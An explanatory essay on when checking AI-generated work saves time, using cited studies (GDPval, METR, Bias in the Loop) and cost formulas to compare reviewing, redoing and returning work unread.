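The loss should include harm to other people. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who can do a task themselves, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to an AI without checking. Workers who weigh only their own effort and rewards may rationally check less than their employer would want. Slightly worse checking skills can also be enough to make a worker stop checking altogether. These results are theoretical, but they give organisations a reason to decide how much checking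 a type of work needs instead of leaving it to each reviewer.

Lijo uses published results to calculate how long an error can take to fix before AI assistance stops saving time. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, consultants did a task chosen because the AI was bad at it. Those who had GPT-4 and some training in using it finished 11.5 minutes sooner than those without AI, but were right 60.0% of the time instead of 84.5%. The AI therefore saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to fix.

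### When to return work unread

The formula also gives a reason to enforce intake requirements. If the supplier report arrives without its script, and rebuilding the calculation would take four hours, the most valuable check takes longer than the 2.4 hours it saves, whereas asking for the script takes five minutes. A reviewer should return work unread when it lacks something the submitter could supply much faster than the reviewer could reconstruct it.

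Returning the work is even more worthwhile when several people will read it. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) points out that an author has to organise an argument only once, while every reader has to reconstruct a badly organised one. If five people would each spend an hour working out which source supports which claim, the submitter can save them five hours in total by adding this information.

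Reviewers should also avoid repairing the work themselves. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people judged an AI's suggestions. Those who had to correct the errors they flagged put in less effort and accepted more wrong suggestions. The task was simple annotation, but reviewers of reports may also be less willing to notice a problem if they will have to fix it. Sending the work back avoids this but causes a delay, which may do more harm than the missing item when a deadline is close.

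### Reviewing or redoing

Sometimes it is cheaper to do the work again than to check it properly. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI give a simple way to compare the two in *GDPval* (2025), a set of tasks based on the work of experienced professionals. They assume that an expert reviews the model's attempt once and does the whole task herself if it isn't good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − chance of acceptance) × time to do the task oneself

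Across 220 tasks, experts needed 404 minutes on average to do the work and 109 minutes to assess a model's version. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, and graders preferred its version to the human one 39% of the time. If an expert accepts the model's version at that rate and does the task herself when she rejects it, her expected time is about 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times as fast as working alone. With GPT-4o, whose acceptance rate would be only 12.5%, she would be slower than working alone.

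When the AI's work has already arrived, reviewing is quicker on average if:

chance of acceptance > review time ÷ time to do the task oneself

With the GDPval averages, checking makes sense if the work has more than a 27% chance of passing. If an analyst would need 12 hours to redo the supplier report, spending 3.5 hours checking it makes sense if it has at least a 29% chance of passing. If adequate checking would take nine hours, the chance has to be at least 75%, and the analyst should probably redo the report instead.

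The GDPval figures could be wrong in either direction. Patwardhan and colleagues used grading time to estimate review time, and many of the versions that lost to the human one were still acceptable. They also assumed that a rejected version would save the expert no work. Lijo calculates that if rejected versions needed almost no repair, GPT-5 would make the expert up to 3.56 times as fast. But the calculation leaves out the harm from errors that get past the review, which can be severe in some fields. Newer models presumably pass more often than these two.

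When the stakes are high, the expected loss from errors that review misses can be large enough to justify an independent analysis. Before the company signs the contract, the expected loss from defects missed by the 3.5 hours of checks is about 72 hours. If an independent analysis took 12 hours and halved that loss, it would save about 36 hours, so it would be well worth doing even if the AI's report is probably sound.

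On small tasks, checking can easily take longer than doing the work. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) finds that an AI's hints don't help when verifying them would take more effort than the person's first answer did. According to Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, the legal scholar Joshua Yuvaraj argues more broadly that verifying AI output in legal practice costs more than the AI saves. That seems plausible for court filings, where lawyers have to check every authority, but less so for an internal summary.

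It is better to make this choice before anyone generates the work. In *Cheap AI Output Can Still Be Expensive Work. Here’s How to Tell*, Myers (2026) suggests estimating how long a competent person would need to check a hard case rather than a polished demonstration. Myers discloses that he founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI, and he offers this as advice rather than research.

### What checking costs in practice

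Most figures for the cost of checking come from surveys, and they differ widely:

- Workday found that people spent nearly 40% of the time they saved with AI on rework, according to Semafor's *Time well spent?* (2026).
- Foxit found that executives saved 4.6 hours a week and spent 4 hours 20 minutes validating the output, or about 94% of the saving. Other users spent slightly more time validating than they saved. One of its executives reports this in TechRadar's *The verification economy is redefining productivity*.
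- Use.AI found that 39% of its 8,316 respondents said checking AI work had taken longer than making their own version, according to TechRadar's *Workers are spending more time correcting AI-generated content than doing actual work*.

These companies all sell software, and their figures depend on what people remember or believe about their own time. Such beliefs can be badly wrong. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at METR in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, with AI use allowed at random. The developers took 19% longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

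The 19% figure is out of date. METR (2026) later estimated that AI reduced the time some of the same developers needed by 18%, with a range from 38% less time to 9% more. Many developers refused to take part or withheld tasks because they didn't want to work without AI, so the true saving may be larger. It is also hard to judge individual tasks from an average. Lijo calculates that AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks in the original trial.

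In organisations, the person who saves time with AI may not be the one who checks the work. Tate and Yang, in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, describe people who generate a 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes and pass it to an expert, who then needs hours to correct it. They estimate that the author used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, and that these shares have reversed. They draw on a panel discussion with people from industry, not on measurements.

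The software researcher Martin Monperrus concludes that AI should review AI output and that people shouldn't check it at all, because they can't keep up. The formula partly supports this, since a quick check can be worthwhile even if it misses a lot. Suppose an AI review finds 20% of the gaps in the supplier report's argument, and the manager needs half an hour to sort through its comments. The review saves 1.2 hours, or 2.4 hours for each hour spent, which ranks it second only to rerunning the script. But it would miss most of the gaps, so for the contract, the manager's own reading remains worthwhile.

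### Working with poor estimates

A team can measure how long its checks take, but it will rarely know the other inputs well. If calculations were wrong in 3 of its last 20 reports, the estimated error rate is 15%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. Across that range, rerunning the script would save between one and 12 hours for each hour spent, so it would save at least as much time as it takes. If central sources failed to support the text in 4 of the 20 reports, reading the ten sources could save anywhere from half an hour to four hours for each hour spent, so it might take more time than it saves.

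When the estimates are this uncertain, assuming too many defects is safer than assuming too few. In one of Lijo's examples, someone who estimates the error rate at a tenth of its true value spends about 12 minutes less on each piece of work, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the later damage is included. Someone who estimates it at ten times its true value loses only about seven minutes. These numbers depend on Lijo's assumptions about how checking works.

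Lijo also tested how a wrong estimate affected an AI reviewer that checked short financial briefs with planted errors. When the reviewer had the correct rate, that 30% of the briefs contained an error, it caught every error. When Lijo told it that only 3% did, it checked far fewer figures, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Lijo tested only one model, and its instructions specified the costs of checking and of errors, so people may behave differently.

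Teams can improve their estimates by keeping records. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-generated course materials, recommends logging how long each item takes to check and what the checker changes, so that teams can see if checking declines. The log would also show how often each check finds something, but not how many defects the reviewers missed. The team would still have to plant defects to measure its detection rates.
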